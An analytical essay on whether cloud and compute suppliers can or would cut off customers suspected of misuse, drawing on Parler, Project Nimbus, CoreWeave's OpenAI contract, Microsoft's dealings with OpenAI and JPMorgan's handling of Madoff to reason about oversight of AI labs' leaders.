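Microsoft held no stake in its customer, a government, and the money involved was small by Microsoft's standards. If the Unit 8200 partnership had been worth $900 million over five years, near the top of "hundreds of millions", it would have brought in $180 million a year, about 1/37 of what Anthropic must spend with Microsoft in an average year. Under the model of the owner's decision, Microsoft would be justified in giving up the $900 million on a 50% suspicion if L + P − G exceeded $1.8 billion. The corresponding figure for cutting off Anthropic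 in the Amazon example was $40 billion.

Microsoft could keep its costs down by disabling only a few of the ministry's many separate subscriptions. A partial cut-off would be much less useful against a lab, whose leaders can move a private project to other machines. A complete cut-off might work better against a lab than against Unit 8200, which mainly needed storage and could buy it from any large cloud company. A lab could copy a model with a trillion weights, about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, to another company's servers in under three minutes, but it would still have to find tens of thousands of available chips to run the model at the same scale.

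## Amazon's removal of Parler and the Project Nimbus contract

Microsoft's contract apparently left it free to switch off part of the Israeli military's service. Amazon used a similar right in January 2021, when it cut off Parler, a small social network, within days of the attack on the US Capitol. Later that year, Amazon and Google won the Project Nimbus contract, under which they reportedly agreed not to suspend the Israeli government even if it broke their rules. Customer size partly explains why cloud companies act against some customers and give up the right to act against others, but the amount of money matters less than which side had more bargaining power when they signed.

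### Four days in January 2021

Parler called itself a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to delete as few users' posts as possible. It had run on Amazon's cloud since June 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts by the time Amazon removed it.

The two companies disagree about what happened before the attack, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Amazon said it had received reports around the November 2020 election that Parler was failing to deal with posts inciting violence, and had repeatedly raised the problem. Parler said Amazon had seemed keen to expand their relationship, and had first told it of a breach only hours before the service stopped.

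On 6 January, supporters of President Trump attacked the Capitol. Two days later Twitter and Facebook banned Trump, and people rushed to Parler on speculation that he would move there. Parler later admitted that it had a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. On 9 January, Amazon told Parler by email that it posed "a very real risk to public safety" and would lose its service at 11:59 p.m. on 10 January. Parler went offline that night.

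The court order does not state how much Parler paid Amazon. Amazon's cloud business took in about $45 billion in 2020, so even a bill of $1 million a month would have been less than 0.03% of its revenue.

### Why the judge did not restore the service

Parler sued on 11 January and asked for an order putting it back online while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later. To get such an order, a company normally has to show that it will probably win its case, that without the order it will probably suffer harm that money can't repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor the order.

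Parler relied on a clause that gave either company 30 days to fix a serious breach. But the next clause let Amazon end the contract immediately, on notice, whenever it had the right to suspend the service, which it had whenever the customer was in breach. Parler would therefore get the 30 days only if Amazon chose to allow them. Parler had promised that its users' posts would comply with Amazon's acceptable-use policy, and it did not deny that some of them broke it. Judge Rothstein did not need to decide which company was telling the truth about the earlier warnings.

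Parler also accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter, whose users, it said, posted the same kind of material without consequences. Rothstein found no evidence that the companies had acted together. They had signed an agreement in December 2020, but Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service. The case therefore doesn't show whether Amazon is more lenient with bigger customers, because Amazon could not have suspended that service.

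She accepted that Parler's losses might be irreparable, since the company said it faced "extinction", but Parler had conceded that damages could make up for much of the harm. She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest required Amazon to host violent posts. Her ruling didn't dismiss Parler's claims, but a trial could take years, which is too long for a social network to go without servers.

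### What Israel obtained from Amazon and Google

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, initially for seven years, to move data from Israel's ministries, security services and military units onto Amazon's and Google's clouds. In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported its terms, citing leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a finalised version of the contract.

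Israeli officials had worried that campaigners might sue the companies in Europe, or that employees and shareholders might press them to drop Israel as a customer. According to the documents, the contract therefore prohibits Amazon and Google from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use violates their terms or they later change their policies. If they restricted it anyway, they would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. According to a government memo, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms to the contract.

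Google has repeatedly said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. That could be true and still mean little, because a customer can agree to a policy that the supplier has no power to enforce. The Intercept reported in 2024 that "adjusted" policies applied to Nimbus in place of Google's usual ones.

### A warning in the form of a payment

Israel's second demand was reportedly for a way around gag orders from foreign courts. A court that orders a cloud company to hand over a customer's data can also forbid the company to tell the customer. The contract's term for this workaround is "special compensation".

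Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company would pay the Israeli government a four-digit sum in shekels, formed from the foreign country's dialling code followed by zeros. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the gag order ruled out even this hint, the company would pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000, and Israel would know that some country had obtained its data but not which one.

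The payment would come too late to stop the transfer, but it would alert Israel to a secret investigation. Israel could then lobby the foreign government or move other data out of reach. Several former US prosecutors and other experts told The Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and might break American secrecy orders, though some thought it could comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials reportedly noted that their demands "might collide" with US law, and that the companies would then have to break either the contract or the law.

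Both companies deny evading their legal obligations. Amazon said it has no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". Google said the idea that it would evade its duties was "categorically wrong". Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025) also includes denials from both. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law was baseless.

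None of these statements denies that the contract contains the clause. Google declined to say which demands it had accepted, and neither company answered when asked whether it had ever sent such a payment. The reports and the denials could both be accurate if no gag order has yet covered Israel's data, or if the companies would rather break the contract than disobey a court.

A lab with the same arrangement would learn when investigators had secretly obtained its data, so if the lab's leaders were the suspects, the cloud company would be warning them.

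### Whether size explains the difference

Amazon could easily have done without the money from either Parler or Israel. Spread evenly over seven years, the Nimbus contract brings in about $171 million a year for Amazon and Google together. If Amazon receives half, that is about 0.2% of its 2020 cloud revenue.

Israel's bargaining power came from making companies compete for the contract and setting the terms in advance. A Google lawyer warned colleagues that if the company won, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" favourable to the government. Amazon and Google reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept the conditions. Winning also gave them a foothold with an entire government, which may have been worth more than the $1.2 billion. Parler had no companies bidding for its business, and its contract let Amazon cut off its service at once.

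Public outrage explains the timing of the Parler decision better than size does. Amazon says it had complained to Parler for weeks without suspending it. It acted three days after a deadly riot, when Apple and Google were also removing Parler from their app stores. Employees and investors have protested against Nimbus too, but neither Amazon nor Google is known to have suspended any Israeli user. The contract may be the reason, but the companies might have resisted the protests without it.

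Parler's posts were also public, so Amazon could collect examples for the judge without opening a private file. In the model of the owner's decision, q (the suspicion of misuse) was close to 100% and C (the cost of suspending the customer) was tiny. Amazon says it has no "visibility" into what Nimbus customers run, so q depends on leaks, and the penalties for suspension raise C. If the penalty for suspending Israel were $1.2 billion, the value of the whole contract, then with q at 50%, L + P − G would have to be $2.4 billion higher than without the penalty to justify suspension.

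Parler and Israel differed in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show how much each one mattered. Microsoft offers a closer comparison because it also served the Israeli military, under separate contracts. It cut off part of that service, which Nimbus reportedly forbids Amazon and Google to do. This suggests that the contract matters more than the size of the customer, although Amazon hasn't faced leaked evidence about Nimbus as specific as the evidence Microsoft faced.

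Large customers don't always get protection either. Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX was worth more in a month than Nimbus is in seven years, yet Anthropic still accepted the 90-day notice clause. Chips were scarce, and SpaceX had them available. Musk later said that SpaceX had agreed to only a six-month lease, though The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* points out that SpaceX's filing mentioned no such limit. A lab whose supplier publicly reinterprets their deal has good reason to want firmer terms.

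### OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave

In March 2025, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips, announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion, more than six times CoreWeave's revenue for the previous year (CoreWeave, 2025). OpenAI also received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares, so in this case the lab part-owns the cloud company. By September, the two companies' contracts came to about $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025).

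CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is public because CoreWeave had to file it with the US securities regulator, though it blacked out some of the terms. It says CoreWeave may not suspend the service "at any time for any reason", with a short list of exceptions:

- a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires a suspension
- a binding demand from a regulator that oversees CoreWeave
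- outages that both companies have agreed on, or that OpenAI has requested for security reasons
- disasters and other events beyond CoreWeave's control
- unpaid bills that OpenAI does not dispute

CoreWeave explicitly has no right to end the contract if OpenAI uses the machines illegally or against the acceptable-use policy. In that case, it can only make OpenAI cover the cost of claims that outsiders bring against CoreWeave.

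OpenAI's liability for those claims is uncapped, which gives it some financial reason to behave. But CoreWeave has nothing to recover unless an outsider sues it, and most victims of insider misuse would not know whose data centre the lab had used.

CoreWeave does not give every large customer these terms. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, also from 2025, lets it suspend the service temporarily, at its own discretion, to protect the security of its network, and makes any violation of the acceptable-use policy a breach of contract. Meta's deal was worth up to about $14 billion, not far below what OpenAI had committed by May, so deal size alone does not explain why OpenAI got more protection. OpenAI had more reason to bargain for this clause because it rented nearly all of its computing, while Meta has huge data centres of its own and could probably survive a suspension.

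| Contract | May the owner suspend a customer for breaking its rules? |
|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, 2018 | Yes, immediately on notice |
| Amazon, Google and Israel, 2021, as reported | No, and it would face penalties if it did |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI, 2025 | No, it can only recover the cost of outsiders' claims |
| CoreWeave and Meta, 2025 | Temporarily, if the security of its network is at stake |

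OpenAI's clause is easy to defend. Hundreds of millions of people use its models, and a supplier that could shut the models down over its own reading of a vague policy would have a lot of power over those users. The supplier might also be a competitor looking for a pretext to shut them down. The contract leaves the decision to courts and regulators, who are at least publicly accountable. In the Project Nimbus contract, Israel reportedly wanted protection from foreign courts as well.

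Other labs can ask for the same protection. Anthropic added CoreWeave to its suppliers in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) describes the deal as multiyear and worth billions. A supplier that insists on its right to suspend service may lose the next order to one that doesn't, as Microsoft reportedly lost Nimbus. But a lab has leverage mainly over new orders. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and could not quickly move that work elsewhere.

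### If CoreWeave suspected OpenAI's leaders

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI would make it hard for CoreWeave's engineers to notice if OpenAI's leaders were using 20,000 of CoreWeave's chips to break into a competitor's network. CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to check OpenAI's data for legal problems. It may collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, capacity use and security events, and these must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information. Reading chip counters to work out what kind of job OpenAI was running would probably break that rule. OpenAI may also carry out hacking tests and malware research on CoreWeave's systems, so some attack traffic there would look normal.

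CoreWeave could still take its suspicion to OpenAI's board. It could not suspend the service, and volunteering its records to the police would breach its confidentiality promise, which allows disclosure only when the law requires it. A judge might refuse to enforce that promise against a company that had reported a serious crime, but CoreWeave would be taking a risk.

The police could ask a court to order a suspension if they found enough evidence without CoreWeave's records. If the court agreed, CoreWeave would have to tell OpenAI immediately, unless the law forbade it, and share whatever it knew about the reason. If OpenAI wanted to fight the order, CoreWeave would have to cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help. Israel reportedly asked for payments that would alert it despite a gag order, but CoreWeave's duty to warn OpenAI would not apply under one.

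CoreWeave's staff could also switch off the machines in breach of the contract. OpenAI would then have a much stronger case than Parler did, because Parler lost mainly because Amazon had the right to cut it off. A judge might still refuse to order the machines turned back on if the danger to the public was obvious. If the suspicion proved wrong, CoreWeave could owe OpenAI a ruinous amount, because the contract's cap on damages does not apply to wilful misconduct.

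## What Microsoft knew about OpenAI's leaders

In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's donors knew what its leaders were planning. The email is the closest public example of a compute owner noticing possible wrongdoing by the heads of a lab it supplied. Microsoft later invested billions in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud supplier. The email became public because Elon Musk, one of those donors, sued both companies in 2024.

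### The email and the donors

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public's benefit. Musk gave it about $38 million, a third of it for offices. From 2016 Microsoft sold OpenAI computing at a discount, and OpenAI named Microsoft as a sponsor. These facts come from *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026), a California federal judge's ruling on which of Musk's claims deserved a trial.

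By 2017, the founders believed they needed far more money than donors would give. Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman assured him they wanted to. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they turned OpenAI into a company three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying for the offices until 2020.

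A few weeks after Musk left, Altman told Microsoft about a planned commercial venture that would sell hardware and services for training AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, passed the plan to colleagues. Scott replied, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He added that he could not imagine they had paid for an open research effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

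Scott learned of the plan from a business conversation, not from anything in a data centre. The strongest evidence about the founders' intentions was in Brockman's notes, which Microsoft could not read and which emerged only through the lawsuit. But Microsoft could easily have asked Altman what he had told the donors, or asked Musk himself. The ruling mentions no answer to Scott's question and no attempt to get one.

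### What Microsoft bought

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested four months later. The agreement made Microsoft the only cloud supplier to both the nonprofit and the subsidiary, and gave it the exclusive right to sell one of their models for a year. Microsoft also promised to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, and later expanded both the computing capacity and its rights to the technology.

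| Agreement | Microsoft's investment | The most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first, rising by 20% a year from 2025 | 6 |

Microsoft added another $750 million in late 2024. It could not have earned these returns from a charity, so the change that Scott had questioned also made OpenAI a good investment.

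This makes G large in the model of the owner's decision. Suppose that in 2019 Microsoft saw a one-in-ten chance of receiving the full $20 billion and otherwise expected nothing. G would then have been $2 billion, twice the $1 billion Microsoft was risking. If L was at most that $1 billion, Microsoft had no financial reason to raise Scott's question with the donors unless P, the expected penalty for silence, exceeded $1 billion.

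Microsoft's lawyers obtained some protection from OpenAI, which stated in each of the three main agreements that the deal would not break any obligation to anyone else. Such clauses are routine, and they let an investor rely on the other side's word instead of investigating.

In September 2020, Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives the next month record a wish not "to get caught up in something", apparently because Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI. Nadella said the company needed to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". The notes are too short to show whether the executives feared a lawsuit, a regulator or bad publicity. Five months later, Microsoft invested another $2 billion in OpenAI.

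In February 2022, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted to restructure OpenAI again, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to its largest investment, of $10 billion.

### When helping becomes a wrong of its own

Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which obliged OpenAI's leaders to use the money for an open, nonprofit project. He said they had breached that duty and Microsoft had helped them. Under California law, someone who helps with a breach of duty is liable if three things are true:

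1. Another person breached a duty.
2. The helper knew that the conduct was a breach.
3. The helper gave substantial assistance or encouragement.

Microsoft disputed only the second point at this stage, so the judge did not have to decide whether its money and computing were substantial assistance, though they could well have been. Under *Casey v. U.S. Bank*, the 2005 California decision she relied on, even ordinary banking transactions can count if the bank knows which wrong it is assisting. Renting out chips is just as ordinary for a compute owner, so a case against a compute owner would usually depend on what it knew.

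The helper must have actual knowledge of the specific wrong. In *Casey*, insiders had looted their company through accounts at several banks. The company's bankruptcy trustee alleged that the banks knew of suspicious transactions, but not that they knew of the theft, so the claim failed. Gonzalez Rogers quotes a later decision under which a "hunch that something fishy was going on" is not enough. A compute owner that sees 20,000 chips doing unexplained work has at most a hunch.

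Few companies write down that they are knowingly helping someone breach a duty, so a court may infer actual knowledge from circumstances showing that the company *must* have known. Showing that a more careful company *would* have known is not enough. Suppose a lab's board forbids a project, and the chief executive then asks the compute owner to continue it on machines that the lab's auditors can't see. If the owner has read the board's decision and agrees to the request, a jury could infer that it knew about the breach, even if none of its staff ever said so.

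Microsoft argued that no witness said anyone had told it about a duty to Musk. OpenAI's application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with him, and OpenAI had promised Microsoft that their deals broke no obligations. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that this evidence contradicted Musk's account, but she found enough evidence in his favor for a trial. She cited Scott's email, the notes from October 2020, and evidence that Microsoft's executives knew about OpenAI's charitable mission, Musk's donations and the plan to take control from the nonprofit.

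She ruled only that a reasonable jury could decide for Musk, not that she believed him. When deciding whether to hold a trial, a judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the party that wants one.

The evidence for a finding of actual knowledge looks thin. Scott was asking about a hardware venture, not the subsidiary that OpenAI created a year later. He doubted that the donors would approve, but that doesn't show he knew OpenAI owed them a legal duty. The 2022 plan is closer to the breach that Musk alleged, but a nonprofit can sometimes give up control of a company lawfully. Even so, one sceptical email helped keep Microsoft in a case that went to trial eight years later, with Nadella among the witnesses.

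### A verdict about dates

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict. The deadline was three years and Musk sued in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong before August 2021.

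The claim against Microsoft also failed, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Microsoft said that the facts and timeline "have long been clear". The jury answered only the verdict form's questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders breached a duty or whether Microsoft knew of any breach.

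Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. His chances look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this jury's finding. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thinks successful challenges to deadlines for filing suit are very rare.

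### When even knowledge is not enough

The US Supreme Court has been more reluctant than California's courts to hold companies liable for what their customers do. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS terrorist attack sued social media companies that had let the group post propaganda and recruit members. The family said the companies knew about this and did too little to stop it. The court called the companies' conduct mostly "passive nonfeasance", or failure to act, and ruled that it did not amount to knowingly helping with the attack.

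Two parts of that decision could matter to a compute owner. First, the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. An owner that supplies the tens of thousands of chips a scheme depends on helps far more than a website that hosts a few videos, so a court might accept less proof of what the owner knew. Second, the social media companies had given ISIS no special treatment, whereas an owner that built an isolated network for a few executives would be treating them differently from other users.

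The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) went further. In roughly two years, Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that its customers' connections were being used to pirate music. In that time it cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the piracy it was told about. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

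The Supreme Court threw out that verdict. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it encouraged them to infringe or designed the service for that purpose. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to serve the customer is not enough. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the ruling seems to end a test based on knowledge and material help that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

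Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but wanted a narrower rule. She would have kept companies liable for serving a particular customer they know is almost certain to break the law. Cox did not have that knowledge, because each notice identified only a connection, which anyone in a household or a university might have been using.

A compute owner often has the same difficulty with a lab, because it knows which company rents the machines but not which of several thousand employees started a job. But if the chief executive asks the owner for help directly, the owner knows who is responsible, and Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox would not apply.

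*Cox* interprets copyright law and *Taamneh* an anti-terrorism law, so neither decides what counts as helping with a breach of duty in California. A compute owner's liability may depend on which law a lab's leaders broke. If the owner only knew that they were training a model on pirated books, *Cox* would probably protect it. If it knew that they were using the lab's chips to defraud the lab's shareholders, California's rule would apply, and the owner could be liable for continuing to rent them the chips.

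### Whether it pays not to look

Liability that depends on actual knowledge gives an owner the same reason not to look as the child abuse law does. We can use the model of the owner's decision to see how strong that reason is. Suppose an owner's suspicion has probability q of being right, and an investigation costing c would settle the matter. If the owner finds misuse, it cuts the lab off, which costs C. Investigating therefore costs c + q × C on average.

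An owner that doesn't look never gains actual knowledge, so it never has to pay P. Its average loss is q × (L − G). Looking is therefore better only when

L − G > C + c/q.

If the owner's suspicion is 5%, an investigation costs $0.1 billion and a cut-off costs $20 billion, L − G must exceed $22 billion for investigating to be worthwhile. The penalty, P, is not in this condition, so even if Congress raised it tenfold, this owner would be no more willing to investigate. An owner that planned to stay silent whatever it found would have even less reason to look, since it would pay for the investigation and then risk the penalty as well. If the law also punished owners that *should* have known, P would return to the left-hand side of the condition, and a larger penalty would encourage them to look.

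*Cox* creates a different problem, because an owner that faces no penalty even when it knows about misuse has no legal reason to avoid finding out, but also none to act on what it finds. Sotomayor warned that internet providers could now sell connections to every known pirate "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement". Congress had tried to avoid this in 1998 by protecting providers from liability if they had a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat offenders, but providers that are not liable anyway have little need for that protection.

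Courts do not always excuse deliberate ignorance. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court held that a company counts as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An owner who sees only a 5% chance that something is true falls far short of that standard.

The actual-knowledge rule may do more harm by discouraging people from writing down their doubts. Scott's email was the first item on the judge's list of evidence against Microsoft. A cautious lawyer could advise executives to raise such questions by phone or not at all. Microsoft's 2025 review of the Israeli military's use of Azure depended on internal emails and messages, and it would have had less to review if its staff had learned not to write anything awkward.

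### The joint safety board and the test in India

From 2021, Microsoft also had a formal role in checking OpenAI's models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed that the board would review models above certain levels of capability before they were first released or used in a product. Staff documented in detail the risks they had found and the tests they had run, and the board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

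This gave Microsoft information about OpenAI's models that it could not have got from power meters or bills. But the board reviewed a model only when a release or product was planned, so it might never have seen one that OpenAI's leaders kept for their own use.

Microsoft committed the best-known breach of the procedure in 2022, when it tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had approved the model. A former OpenAI employee made this public through The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied the test and then acknowledged it, according to Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress who wrote to Altman that summer about OpenAI's safety practices.

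Microsoft had given a less complete account in 2023, after Bing's new chatbot alarmed some users. It told Semafor that in late 2020 it had begun testing a chat feature in India "based on earlier models". That may well be true of the first tests, but the statement leaves out what Microsoft added in 2022.

OpenAI had advised against the test, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI also reportedly warned Microsoft that an early GPT-4 model in Bing might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Microsoft released the chatbot anyway in February 2023, and it gave such answers, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

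The danger in India seems to have been small. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test at the Musk trial. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test, though they were the people who most needed to know, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. In winter 2022 he also told them that the joint safety board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who voted for his brief dismissal in November 2023, found out that it had approved only one.

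Microsoft's members of the joint board presumably knew how many additions they had approved. They could have corrected Altman if they had known what he was telling OpenAI's directors, but there is no sign that they knew. Sending the joint board's decisions directly to the directors would have exposed the error without anyone having to accuse him. Microsoft had a reason to stay silent about the India test, since reporting the breach would have meant admitting that it was responsible.

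The joint board also depended on OpenAI's leaders to submit models for review. According to AI Directory, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in a deposition that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from the safety board's review. Microsoft could notice a missing review if OpenAI released the model or offered it to Azure customers, but not if the model stayed inside the lab.

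### How close Microsoft came to joining in

If Musk's account is right, Microsoft suspected that OpenAI's leaders were misleading their donors and then paid for the plan, which would come close to taking part in it. But OpenAI did not carry out the plan in secret. Altman sent Musk drafts of the subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk did not reply to either, but after the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

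A Microsoft executive who read that announcement could reasonably have concluded that the donors now knew, and that this settled Scott's question. But the disclosure was incomplete. According to Gonzalez Rogers, no evidence suggests that Altman told Musk the details of the profit cap, which was above $250 billion, or told him that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. As an investor, Microsoft was better placed than a donor to learn such things.

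OpenAI denies deceiving anyone. OpenAI (2025) argued in court that its leaders' statements to Musk were not the kind that can amount to fraud, and that he had not justifiably relied on them. At the trial, it said it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not control the company. Musk himself had proposed in 2018 that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company, for funding. Microsoft would have had to take sides in a quarrel between founders if it had tried to enforce Musk's version of their agreement.

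Microsoft's influence on one of OpenAI's safety promises is more troubling. OpenAI's charter said that if another careful developer came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, considered this his most important safety demand in the 2019 deal with Microsoft. According to Tech Brew's summary of New Yorker reporting on his notes, he found as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a developer. The veto weakened a safeguard to protect an owner's money, but it does not show bad intentions, because an investor has an obvious reason to stop its partner from giving everything to a rival.

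The lawsuit concerned how OpenAI was organised and who would profit, and nobody accused its leaders of using a model covertly. Microsoft could support the conversion openly, with lawyers, signed assurances and press releases. It could not have done the same if Altman had asked it to hide a block of chips from OpenAI's directors. An engineer who received that request would know much more than Scott did in 2018, and Microsoft would struggle to claim afterwards that it had only a suspicion.

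## A bank that suspected its client: JPMorgan and Madoff

A US compute owner that suspects a lab's leaders of misuse can usually keep the suspicion to itself, but a US bank that suspects a client of crime must report it to the government. JPMorgan Chase failed to do so in 2008. Its London staff suspected that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud, told the British authorities and withdrew most of the bank's own money, but the bank filed no report in the United States until the FBI had arrested him. Madoff was running the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, most of which passed through JPMorgan.

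### A duty to report suspicion

The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. For a suspected crime, the threshold is $5,000 if the bank can name a suspect and $25,000 if it can't. The bank normally has 30 days to file but must phone the police at once in urgent cases.

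Because the Act covers "reason to suspect", a bank that had the evidence can't excuse itself by saying its staff drew no conclusion from it. Banks must also run programmes that look for suspicious activity, whereas online companies need not search for child abuse material. *Collaborative Gatekeepers* argues that a law encourages companies to ignore wrongdoing if it punishes them only for helping knowingly or negligently. A duty to report suspicions takes effect earlier, when a bank has less invested in the client.

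Under the Act, a bank also has little to lose by reporting a client. The Act protects the bank from lawsuits over a report, even a mistaken one, though at least one appeals court has limited this to reports made in good faith. The bank must not tell the client about the report, and it may keep the account open. In the model of the owner's decision, secrecy lowers C, because a report that stayed secret would not push down the lab's share price.

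The penalties raise P. Someone who wilfully breaks the reporting rules can go to prison for up to five years, or ten if the offence is part of a larger pattern of crime. Companies pay fines. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $1.3 billion in penalties for the year, nearly all of it from TD Bank.

### What JPMorgan's staff noticed

In January 2014, JPMorgan and federal prosecutors signed an agreement that deferred criminal charges for two years. The bank admitted the facts in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2014). Madoff had banked with JPMorgan or its predecessors since about 1986, and investors had paid roughly $150 billion into his main account.

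In the 1990s, JPMorgan staff noticed that Madoff and a wealthy private client were sending tens of millions of dollars in a circle almost every day, partly through an account at another bank. Because cheques took time to clear, Madoff's balance looked larger than it was and he earned too much interest. The other bank found no legitimate purpose for the transfers, and in 1996 it filed a suspicious activity report and closed Madoff's account. It said it had told JPMorgan about the closure. JPMorgan made the private client repay the interest but let the transfers continue. In December 2001 alone, they came to $6.8 billion. The private client had about $2.3 billion with JPMorgan, which stood to earn some $15 million in fees when he died.

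Other employees doubted Madoff's steady profits. A fund manager wrote in 1998 that they were "possibly too good to be true". In June 2007, traders in London asked to sell about $1 billion of investments linked to Madoff's results, which would have earned their desk $55–70 million. Madoff would not let the bank inspect his business, and the investment bank's chief risk officer refused the traders' request, writing that "we don't do $1 bio trust me deals" ("bio" means billion). A colleague told the officer over lunch that people suspected a Ponzi scheme, but the officer still let the desk risk up to $250 million on Madoff.

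After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, JPMorgan began reducing its investments in hedge funds. An analyst in London looked into Madoff and wrote on 16 October that the bank could not verify his trades or even confirm that his assets existed. On 29 October, JPMorgan named Madoff's firm as the main suspect in a report to Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency. The report described his returns as so much better than his competitors' "as to appear too good to be true - meaning that it probably is".

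By then the bank was withdrawing its own money from "feeder funds", which passed their investors' money to Madoff. Its holdings fell from about $369 million at the start of October to $81 million when the FBI arrested him on 11 December. It lost about $40 million, instead of the roughly $250 million it would have lost without the withdrawals. The bank told the British agency that it was withdrawing money because of its concerns, but suspicion was not the only reason, since the London desk had ordered $78 million of the withdrawals before the analyst wrote his memo.

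Madoff's account held about $3 billion on the day of the British report. Within five business days, $2.45 billion of that had left, including $1.3 billion paid to the two groups of funds that JPMorgan was withdrawing from. In the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the charges, Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, said the bank had "connected the dots when it mattered to its own profit".

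### Why nobody filed in the United States

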